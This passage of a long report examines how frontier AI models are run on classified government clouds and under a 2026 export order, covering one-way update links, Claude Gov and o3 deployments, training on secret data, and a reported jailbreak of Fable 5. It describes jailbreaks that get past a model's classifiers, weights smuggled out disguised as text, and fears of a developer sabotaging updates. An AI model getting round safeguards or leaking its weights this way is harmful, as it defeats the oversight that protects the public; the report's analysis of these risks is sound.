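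Roughly, therefore, engineers finish an update for the public cloud, the supplier sends it up through the one-way link, and cleared operators install it on the secret side. Nothing has to come back the same way. Suppliers had to have the management-plane links ready when the classified service opened, but they had another 180 days to prepare the links for customers' data. A secret cloud can't run for long without updates from less classified systems, but it can run for months before anyone moves a result down to them.

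A cloud with such links is not air-gapped in the strict sense, which allows data to enter only when a person carries it in. Amazon uses the term more loosely. A cloud with links is easier to operate than a strictly air-gapped one, but its isolation depends on the links carrying data in only one direction.

### How long new services take

The JWCC contract required suppliers to offer Secret computing within 60 days of the award and Top Secret computing within 180 days. Within 18 months of the award, they also had to reach what the contract calls commercial parity, meaning the same hardware, services and prices as in their public clouds. The contract terms don't show whether any supplier met these deadlines.

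For each new service after that, the supplier has 30 days from the commercial release to submit it for approval at every classification level. Some services go first through FedRAMP, the civilian government's approval program for clouds, and then to DISA. For those, a second 30-day period starts when FedRAMP approves the service. The deadlines apply to the supplier's paperwork, not to how long officials take to decide. Suppliers can also request exceptions. Parity doesn't cover products that other companies sell through the supplier's marketplace, which could leave out some AI models.

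These intervals are long for AI. New Claude models arrive about every 25 days, so a supplier that used its full 30 days would still be preparing the papers for one model when the next came out. At that pace, Anthropic would release about 21 models in 18 months. The Pentagon wants faster delivery. Its plan for monitoring the suppliers describes ideal performance as making new services available the same day and reaching parity in under six months.

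The same principle applies to chips, since suppliers must replace old hardware at all levels to keep up with their public clouds. New accelerators have to be physically delivered to a secure building, where cleared staff install them. The supplier also has to build enough capacity for a much smaller set of customers.

The best documented delay is in whole companies becoming able to handle Top Secret work. In November 2020, nearly eight years after the CIA signed with Amazon, Nextgov reported that Amazon was still the only supplier able to handle work at every classification level, including Top Secret. Microsoft was the closest to joining it. Accreditation was probably only part of the reason. Amazon held the sole intelligence contract, so its competitors had little to gain from building a Top Secret cloud early. Amazon opened its first Secret region in 2017 and announced the launch of a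 second in 2025, and demand may also explain some of that eight-year gap.

Urgent repairs can be much faster. If the government identifies a critical vulnerability, a supplier must change its infrastructure within eight hours. Anthropic's 2025 fix for misdirected requests took two weeks to roll out fully on Amazon's public cloud. Rules for classified systems mainly delay new things that officials haven't approved yet. An existing system can change within a working day if the customer insists and trained people are already on site.

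### The difference in size

In 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and high-performance computing for the US government, with construction to start in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. Agencies would get access to Nvidia's and Amazon's chips, along with Claude and other models.

That is a very large expansion for government computing but an ordinary one for the AI industry. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Amazon's government plan is about 1.4 times as large. Amazon gives only the total, so the classified share is unknown. If it divided the capacity equally among the three kinds of region, Top Secret would get about 430 megawatts, less than half of Colossus 2. Anthropic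 alone has an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts, nearly four times the government plan.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the four companies' investment plans for the year. The $725 billion total is about $2 billion a day, so the $3.9 billion in JWCC orders equals about two days of that spending. The comparison is loose because the orders pay for years of service, while the $725 billion goes into buildings and equipment, not all of it for AI. The gap would still be very large even with a generous allowance for C2E's unknown orders.

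| | Government clouds | Public AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Planned: nearly 1.3 gigawatts at Amazon, including unclassified GovCloud | Running: about 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. Planned: up to 5 gigawatts at Amazon for Anthropic |
| Spending | Ordered: $3.9 billion under JWCC, about half of it unclassified. Planned: up to $50 billion by Amazon | Planned: about $725 billion by four companies in 2026, for all purposes |
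| Sites | Running: two Secret and two Top Secret regions at Amazon, each with several data centers | Running: data centers of at least three cloud companies for Claude alone |
| Users | Cleared staff of agencies, the military and approved companies | 1.2 billion people a week for ChatGPT |
| Operators | Generally US citizens with Secret or Top Secret clearances | Staff of developers and cloud companies, most without clearances |
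| Update interval | Up to 30 days to submit a new service, plus the official review | About 25 days between new Claude models, and less between software changes |

The number of operators is perhaps the easiest of these differences to overcome. DISA runs 10 data centers of its own and told Perez that more than 1,500 people work on its cloud and data-center operations, or about 150 per center. At that ratio, a public AI service with 50 sites would need 7,500 cleared operators. This estimate could be far off, because DISA's centers are probably quite unlike an AI campus. Meeting a requirement of roughly that size would be expensive and slow, but possible.

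### Which way the secrets move

The more serious difficulty is that the secrets these clouds protect are the customer's data, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and analysts' reports. The software that stores and processes them is largely the same as in the public cloud. If a spy stole Amazon's storage program from a Top Secret region, the agencies would be alarmed about how he got in, but he would learn little from the program that he couldn't have learned from its unclassified version.

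The software isn't secret, so uncleared engineers can develop it before it moves to the classified side. The secrets are already there and mostly stay there. Every user has a clearance, so answers to their queries don't have to leave the classified side.

Using classified weights to serve the public would reverse most of this. The product itself, the weights, would be secret. The engineers who train and adjust them would be creating classified material, so they would need clearances, unlike the people who write Amazon's software. The public's questions would enter the classified system, and every answer would have to be released from it to someone without a clearance.

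Downward transfer is possible, since the Pentagon's contract requires it for customers' data, but serving the public would involve far more data. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users receives ten answers a week, the total is about 20,000 answers every second, far more than any team of human reviewers could read. At two kilobytes per answer, a week's answers would take up 24 terabytes, twelve times the size of a two-terabyte model. The figures of ten answers and two kilobytes are guesses, but a channel that could carry the public's answers could, over time, also carry the weights, unless something at the boundary can tell the two apart.

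The government clouds offer little practice with this problem because they don't need to restrict the volume of data so tightly. The JWCC contract requires each supplier to have at least 40 gigabits per second of capacity for connections with the Pentagon on every continent except Antarctica. At that speed, a two-terabyte file could be transferred in less than seven minutes. That is acceptable when the networks at both ends belong to the same protected system, but a public service connects to the internet.

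The users differ too. An attacker must become an insider, or take over an insider's account, before sending a request to a Top Secret region. A public AI service accepts requests from nearly anyone, so some of its users will be attackers from the start, and they can keep trying for as long as their accounts last.

Answers from a classified model arguably need not be classified, since they don't disclose its weights. If officials accepted that reasoning, nobody would have to declassify 20,000 answers a second, and an automatic check that each output really is an answer could be enough. This would solve the legal problem but not the technical one, because a thief who had got inside the system could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary text.

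### The case from growth

The clouds do support the more modest claim that secure operation can grow. In 2012 the CIA was looking for one supplier and one system. It later signed contracts with five companies, expected to be worth tens of billions of dollars. The value of JWCC orders rose almost twentyfold in little more than two years. Amazon has doubled its classified regions and plans a much larger expansion. AWS now also sells Secret-level computing to cleared organizations in private industry.

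The agencies' commercial clouds grew without abandoning clearances or isolation, which shows that systems under classified rules need not stay small and out of date. Their growth is good evidence that companies can build more secure sites, keep cleared operators on duty around the clock, and bring in commercial software regularly, all of which weights would need.

The clouds' rapid growth is weaker evidence about a classified product. They grew so fast partly because the expensive engineering had already been done outside classified settings, for customers who paid for most of it. A developer that moved its training into a classified environment would lose this advantage, at least for the people who work directly on the weights. Also, about half of JWCC's orders are for unclassified work.

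The AI developer could keep more of the advantage by taking the position an intelligence agency has in these clouds, with the weights as its secret data. Uncleared engineers would still write the serving software, which would reach the secret side through one-way links, as Amazon's updates do. Cleared operators would run the machines. The developer would hold the keys to the stored weights, though the chips would still have to read the weights unencrypted. Only the researchers who train the model or handle its weights would have to work on the secret side.

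That would reduce the number of people who need clearances, perhaps by a lot, and most of its parts already exist. But the model's answers would still have to go out to the public, and the agencies' clouds have no equivalent to that. If the users have clearances too, the answers can stay on the secret network, and a model fits into such a cloud much like any other commercial software.

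## Commercial models copied onto classified networks

In 2024, US agencies began running commercial language models on isolated networks for users with security clearances. The developers kept selling the same models, or closely related ones, to other customers.

### GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies

In May 2024, Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud that was cut off from the internet and that only the US government could reach. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said his team hadn't been sure how to do it when they started in 2022. The isolated version arrived about 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and the intelligence agencies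 still had to test and accredit it.

About 10,000 people could in theory use the service. ChatGPT's weekly users in 2026 outnumber them 120,000 to one. Microsoft ran the cloud, so its operators were probably closest to the weights. Manson's article doesn't cover how the weights got there or how often Microsoft meant to replace them.

The model was static, meaning it could read the files users gave it but did not learn from them. Chappell said this kept the model "clean". If it learned from people's questions, it might later reveal them to somebody else.

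### o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The model would be o1 or another OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By the delivery in May, OpenAI had moved on to o3. The weights arrived in the locked briefcases mentioned earlier, and Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* adds that armed security accompanied them.

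At first, scientists used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, and on August 28 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there. The planned uses of o3 included studying how plutonium ages. Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine a processor with an AI accelerator. If each copy of o3 used a hundred of them, the same guess made earlier for Claude, Venado could hold about 25 copies. The laboratory would need only one delivery, because it could duplicate the file itself.

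Venado serves scientists at Los Alamos and the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. They use the classified copy of OpenAI's models from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses a chatbot. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's models are intended for about 15,000 scientists across all the national laboratories, so the classified copy would have at most that many users. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the tool.

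Moving Venado also cut off some unclassified research projects that had been running on it. This was largely why the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for the summer of 2026. One computer couldn't easily serve both weapons research and less classified science, so each needed its own.

Vox's reporter visited the laboratory in January 2026, and his article, published in April, mentions no successor to o3. If the laboratory was still running o3 then, its copy was nearly a year old. A replacement could presumably arrive by briefcase, as the original did, and this method would allow monthly deliveries, but testing and approving each new model would probably take longer than the trip.

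### A government version of Claude

Anthropic reached classified networks through other companies. Its March 2026 complaint against the government, reprinted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, describes partnerships since 2024 with national security contractors that built Claude into classified systems. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* names the defense software company Palantir as a host. It also reports that Anthropic met the Pentagon's requirements for classified use in late 2024, before any other AI company.

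In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive makes the broader claim that his company was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks (Amodei, 2026). (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Microsoft's GPT-4 service was live months earlier, but Microsoft had not developed the model and the service was still waiting for accreditation, so both companies can claim a first of some kind.

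Anthropic made models for this market, called Claude Gov, by fine-tuning Claude (training it further on a smaller set of examples). According to the complaint, Claude Gov is better at handling classified information, working in important languages and analyzing cybersecurity data. Claude Gov also refuses fewer requests. A civilian model might decline to work with a document marked secret, which would make it useless to an intelligence analyst.

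Anthropic hasn't published the number of users. According to the complaint, Claude is reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked like a chatbot on top of existing software and appeared only in a few tightly controlled places.

The fullest public account of who controls such a copy comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its models, but Anthropic continued to prohibit their use for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and government lawyers argued that the company might tamper with future updates to interfere with military operations.

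Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a court filing quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) that the company lacked the access needed to disable the model. AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* describes the system in the filing as air-gapped and run by a contractor, with no backdoor for Anthropic. According to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), an update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, identified as Amazon. The Pentagon would also have to act to install the update.

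Ramasamy was defending his employer, but the government did little to contradict him. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's lawyer conceded having no evidence that Anthropic could update the copy it had supplied without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way.

### The 2026 agreements

OpenAI agreed to terms with the Pentagon for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth announced that he was cutting Anthropic off. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI will deploy only through the cloud and keep full control of its "safety stack", the software around the model that enforces limits on its use. This software includes classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses, which OpenAI says it will run and update itself. The company also says that engineers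 with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be involved.

So OpenAI presented its continuing influence as a safeguard, and about three weeks later Anthropic swore it had no such influence. Both accounts can be true because the companies set up their deployments differently. But a developer that can update a classifier can make it block more requests, and government lawyers objected that Anthropic might interfere through updates. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't say who must approve a change to the classifiers before it takes effect on a classified network. If the Pentagon must, OpenAI has less control than its statement suggests. The agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new one.

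A company can sign an agreement before its model is available on a government network. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI's models weren't yet available on the Amazon cloud the government used. Elon Musk's xAI had also reached a deal for its Grok model to run on the classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*.

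On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with a much larger group: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is Secret, and Impact Level 7 above it, for "lawful operational use," a phrase quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already supplied the Pentagon's classified clouds, so they had somewhere to host a model. The weights probably enter those clouds through the one-way links that carry other software, but the Pentagon hasn't published the details, the number of users or a schedule for updates.

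### Reading secrets and learning them

There is no sign that officials classified the original weights in any of these cases. GPT-4, o3 and Claude were all on general sale, and classifying one copy of a file that thousands of commercial machines also held would have achieved nothing. The secrets were the users' questions, the documents they gave the model, its answers, and its uses, such as analyzing targets in Iran.

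The armed escort to Los Alamos protected OpenAI's property, the weights of o3. The laboratory also guards much of the United States' nuclear weapons data, so its copy of o3 may be one of the safest anywhere. That does little to keep o3 from a foreign intelligence service, which can try to steal a copy from a commercial data center instead.

Companies could keep selling these models partly because inference doesn't change the weights. When a model answers a question about a secret report, the report's text passes through the chips' memory, and the system may store it in a log. But a digital fingerprint of the weights file would be the same before and after analysts asked a million secret questions.

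Supplying documents with each question also lets the system follow need-to-know rules. It can look up only the reports that a particular analyst may see, add them to the question and discard them afterward, so the same model can serve analysts with different access.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon wanted to go further and let companies train versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go to an accredited data center and be trained there on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the company's employees would see it only in rare cases and only with clearances. Before using classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well models performed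 with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

Training is attractive because it can use far more material than fits into a question. A model trained on years of assessments might recognize a type of vehicle or a unit's habits without an analyst first finding the right reports.

Training a model on classified documents leaves traces of them in the weights. Suppose a sentence in a secret report gives the frequency at which a submarine's pump hums. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct number becomes a more likely continuation of that sentence. If the adjustment is strong enough, perhaps because several reports repeat the figure, anyone who types the beginning of the sentence may get the number. Someone might also get it by accident when asking a general question about submarines.

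The operators can't find that number in the file and delete it, because researchers can't yet tell which weights hold which fact. Even if thousands of test questions bring out no secrets, another question might. Filters on the answers would help, but anyone with the file could run the model without them. The cautious course is to treat the entire file as classified, at the level of the most secret document that went into it.

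If a model is trained on data from several compartments, an analyst admitted to only one may receive facts from the others, because every user queries the same weights. The Pentagon could restrict the model to people admitted to all of the compartments, which would leave few users. It could train a separate model for each compartment, which would multiply the work. Training only on material that all intended users may see seems the most practical choice, but it would leave out some of the most valuable reports.

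### Two lines of the same model

Once a company has trained a copy of its model on classified data, the two versions diverge as engineers without clearances keep improving the original and people with clearances maintain the copy. The copy contains both the company's trade secrets and the government's military secrets. The company couldn't take it back to its own offices, and the government would presumably need the company's agreement to give it to a competitor.

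When the company releases a better base model, the Pentagon can bring in a copy, but that copy has none of the classified training. Someone has to repeat the training on the new model and test the result. Adding the old adjustments to the new weights is unlikely to work well, because those adjustments were made for the old weights.

A repair that changes the weights has the same problem. Suppose the company finds that its public model makes mistakes with dates and corrects this with more training. It can't replace the classified version with the corrected one, since that would remove what the model had learned on the classified side. Engineers with clearances would have to apply the same correction to the classified version and check that it worked. A repair to the serving software is easier, because both versions may be able to use it unchanged.

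Moving a repair from the classified network back to the public version is even harder. If an analyst notices a fault while asking the model about a secret operation, the example that shows the fault is classified. Someone has to reproduce the fault with unclassified text before describing it to the company's engineers without clearance. If they can't, the public version may keep a fault that the cleared team already understands.

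Claude Gov was an earlier case, with less separation between the government and public models. It was a different file from the public Claude and needed its own testing. But according to The Decoder, no company's language model had yet been trained on classified data, so Anthropic could probably develop Claude Gov in much the same way as its other models. Training on classified data would require the machines, and at least some of the people working on them, to be inside a classified environment.

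### What the separation costs

The most visible drawback is delay. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine reported that the technical swap takes minutes. Security reviews and approvals take far longer. Kahn said that even getting Microsoft Office installed at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". The Pentagon allowed six months to phase out Claude. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about seven new models in that time.

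Some of that delay is useful because staff who work with a model for months learn which questions it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that after a change they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. An analyst who gets a new model every 25 days would hardly have time to learn its faults. A classified service probably shouldn't match the pace of public releases, though it would still need a way to install urgent repairs quickly.

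Testing is another expense. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 five leading developers had agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models for national security risks. The center had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the companies also supplied versions with weaker safeguards. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, which matters because some test questions are secret, particularly those about nuclear weapons. In 2024, Anthropic had worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret setting.

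Those results apply only in part to a version with further training, which changes weights throughout the model and so changes what it knows and perhaps how readily it refuses. Claude Gov is designed to refuse less, so the public Claude's response to a dangerous request is a poor guide to how Claude Gov would respond. Testers have to repeat at least some of the evaluations for each version, and they need clearances if the model was trained on classified information.

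The developer also sees less of what its model does. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company can't watch error rates there as it does on its public service, so it depends on the customer to notice and describe problems. For the same reason, it would have had to trust the Pentagon to follow its ban on mass surveillance. OpenAI's arrangement is designed to reduce this loss of visibility, but only OpenAI employees with clearances could check whether the classifiers were working, and they couldn't freely tell their colleagues what they found.

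A small group of other companies does part of the work, letting agencies use commercial models on confidential data (Fortune, 2026). Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage is one of them, put the market at about $2 billion. He has an interest in a high figure, but the developers' own labor is clearly only part of the cost.

In return, the public service continues almost as before. Engineers who build the commercial model don't need clearances, its customers can live anywhere, and the developer can change it as often as it likes. A delay in approving the classified copy affects only the people who use that copy. The arrangement seems well worthwhile for an agency that mainly wants to protect its own information, at least while the number of separate versions stays small. It doesn't help an official who is worried about theft of the commercial weights, because every public copy stays where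 it was.

### The position in late 2026

The agreements with the eight companies were the Pentagon's main way of getting frontier models after the break with Anthropic, but outsiders have little basis for judging them. In July, the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the contractual limits on the use of these models. The announcement of eight agreements also doesn't establish that eight models are in use at every classification level. When MIT Technology Review reported the plan to train on classified data, it was still under discussion, and even the trial with unclassified data had not begun.

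In April 2026 Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts because the federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the company's supply-chain designation, although a judge in California had granted Anthropic's request in a parallel case. The California court later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. According to the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), the government was by then discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in a range of sensitive settings.

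## The June 2026 order on foreign nationals and access for vetted partners

Everyone who used a commercial model on classified networks already had a clearance. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models on the commercial market, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order was an export control and didn't classify the models. But like classified handling, it restricted access based on who the user was, and it applied that restriction to a service designed for almost anyone with an account.

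### The order of June 12

Anthropic released both models, which share the same weights, on June 9. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and a different model, Opus 4.8, answers them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to organizations in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only program for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone with a jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) that fully worked on Fable would therefore have something close to Mythos.

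Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had researchers looking for a way to jailbreak them. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

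Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said that someone from the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but not describing it. Anthropic left them running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

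Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's central passage. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions.

In export law, a foreign person is roughly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic described the order as covering foreign nationals, which would include permanent residents. The difference mattered to some of its staff. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports a rumor that the order had shut out Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at the company, but says he was exempt because he holds a green card.

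### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card and internet address. The card shows where the bank is, and the internet address shows roughly where the customer is, but neither shows citizenship. Location is some help in keeping out foreign adversaries, which Anthropic was already doing, but it doesn't help identify foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

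Checking identity documents for 100 million users would take about 1,700 working years if each document took a clerk two minutes. Software could do most of the checking much faster, but many Americans don't have a passport, and an ordinary driver's license doesn't prove citizenship.

Checking nationality would be harder still for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, points out that people also reach a model through tools their employer has connected to it and through software agents that send it requests automatically. A Canadian programmer might use Fable all day through a code editor without having an Anthropic account. To comply, every business customer would have to sort its staff by nationality, and some would have to sort their customers too.

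Even the small group with access to Mythos had this problem. Anthropic knew each organization in Glasswing, but large companies employ foreign nationals. The order therefore cut these organizations off from a tool that Anthropic had given them for defense.

### An export without a shipment

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. The department can send one without issuing a new regulation or taking public comment. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require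 a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer, the law can treat this as an export even though the technology has not left the country.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that these powers cover everything Lutnick used them for. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that giving someone remote access to cloud software was not an export if no source code or technology was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The military intelligence rule applies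 to particular countries, but Lutnick's license requirement covered every foreign person. The lawyers do accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave him a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Under the department's older reading, sending a file of weights abroad might be an export, but having the model answer a foreigner's question would not be. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 followed that reading and placed controls on weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, and in June 2026 it restricted the use of two models. This approach is nearly the reverse of classified handling, which starts with the object and limits who may have access to it.

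Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export was the weights, the act of inference or the capability. The regulations make this clear when a company releases a file, but they fit poorly with a model that answers a stranger in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the basic difficulty as a mismatch between weights that remain in the United States and capabilities that companies sell worldwide. He may be too confident about where the weights are, since Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon provided for more inference, and so more copies of the weights, in Asia and Europe. If Anthropic had Fable's weights on foreign machines, the order would also have covered something much closer to an ordinary export.

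Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which made a court less likely to decide that question.

### The government's case

Lutnick gave no reasons for the order, so the case for it comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They argued first that the danger was exceptional. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed that Amazon and the other companies had found a way to use Fable to reach the full hacking abilities of the more advanced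 model. Anthropic itself had restricted the first Mythos to a limited group in April because it considered wider distribution too risky. If a jailbreak could unlock those abilities in Fable, anyone with a Fable account could have used it to get around that restriction.

One official also said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Such a delay can help a lot, because defenders who fix a flaw before attackers find it prevent the harm it could have caused.

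Officials were angriest about Anthropic's conduct. They had asked the company to pause access, and it had not. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. Fox Business reports that officials had told the company Fable would be the first test of the new executive order on AI, and that they took its response as a sign the company wasn't serious. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. Tom's Hardware reports that, in his view, the administration valued the company's technology and thought the matter would be easy to resolve.

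Concern about unauthorized Chinese access may have been another reason. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists it among the reported causes. According to Hoefer, the more specific claim that a group linked to China had used Mythos and might copy its abilities comes from a single source. Anthropic said officials had never raised that claim.

### Anthropic's objection

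Anthropic complied and published its objections the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its factual argument was that the jailbreak was trivial. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The government had given the company only verbal evidence.

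Anthropic also said that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company had said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks. It claimed only that the safeguards made serious jailbreaks rare, hard to develop and short-lived.

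Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of this kind. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

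Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 150 security experts signed an open letter calling on officials to lift the restrictions, according to NDTV's *What To Believe?*.

On June 30, Anthropic conceded that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had left this out. But the company also said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners whom the order kept from using Fable could still get the same help from a Chinese model.

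Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what was in Amazon's report. They are good evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, but weaker evidence about future jailbreaks, which are what a cautious official would worry about. The Commerce Department issued the order, but Anthropic reports that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

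The nationality rule was also a poor fit for the stated danger, however serious the jailbreak was, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American. If Fable's safeguards had failed, barring foreigners would have left the model open to American criminals, and to any foreign spy willing to pay one for an account. A pause for all users would have addressed that danger much better. Officials had asked for one at 1 p.m., and the nationality rule gave them the same result by 10 p.m. The rule may have served mainly as the quickest legal way to a shutdown that they had no power to order directly.

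### Inside the company

The order stopped many of Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models their company had just released. The New York Times, as cited by the German broadcaster DW, called the order "unusually expansive", since it could also keep staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain from using the models.

NDTV, citing the same newspaper, reports that managers' explanations changed several times. Managers told some workers that foreign companies could gain access to the models and told others about a serious security flaw. Nearly a week later, many employees still didn't know why the government had acted. One wrote to colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

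Before the dispute, people had suggested that the June executive order ban foreign nationals from working on such models, but the ban never reached a draft, according to a source cited in Gold (2026), *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*. The week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, possibly by helping to vet personnel (Homeland Security Newswire, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*). Vetting would let a company keep a trusted foreign engineer, but the order of June 12 had no such step, except that Anthropic could apply for a license.

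### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15, and the two sides talked daily. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

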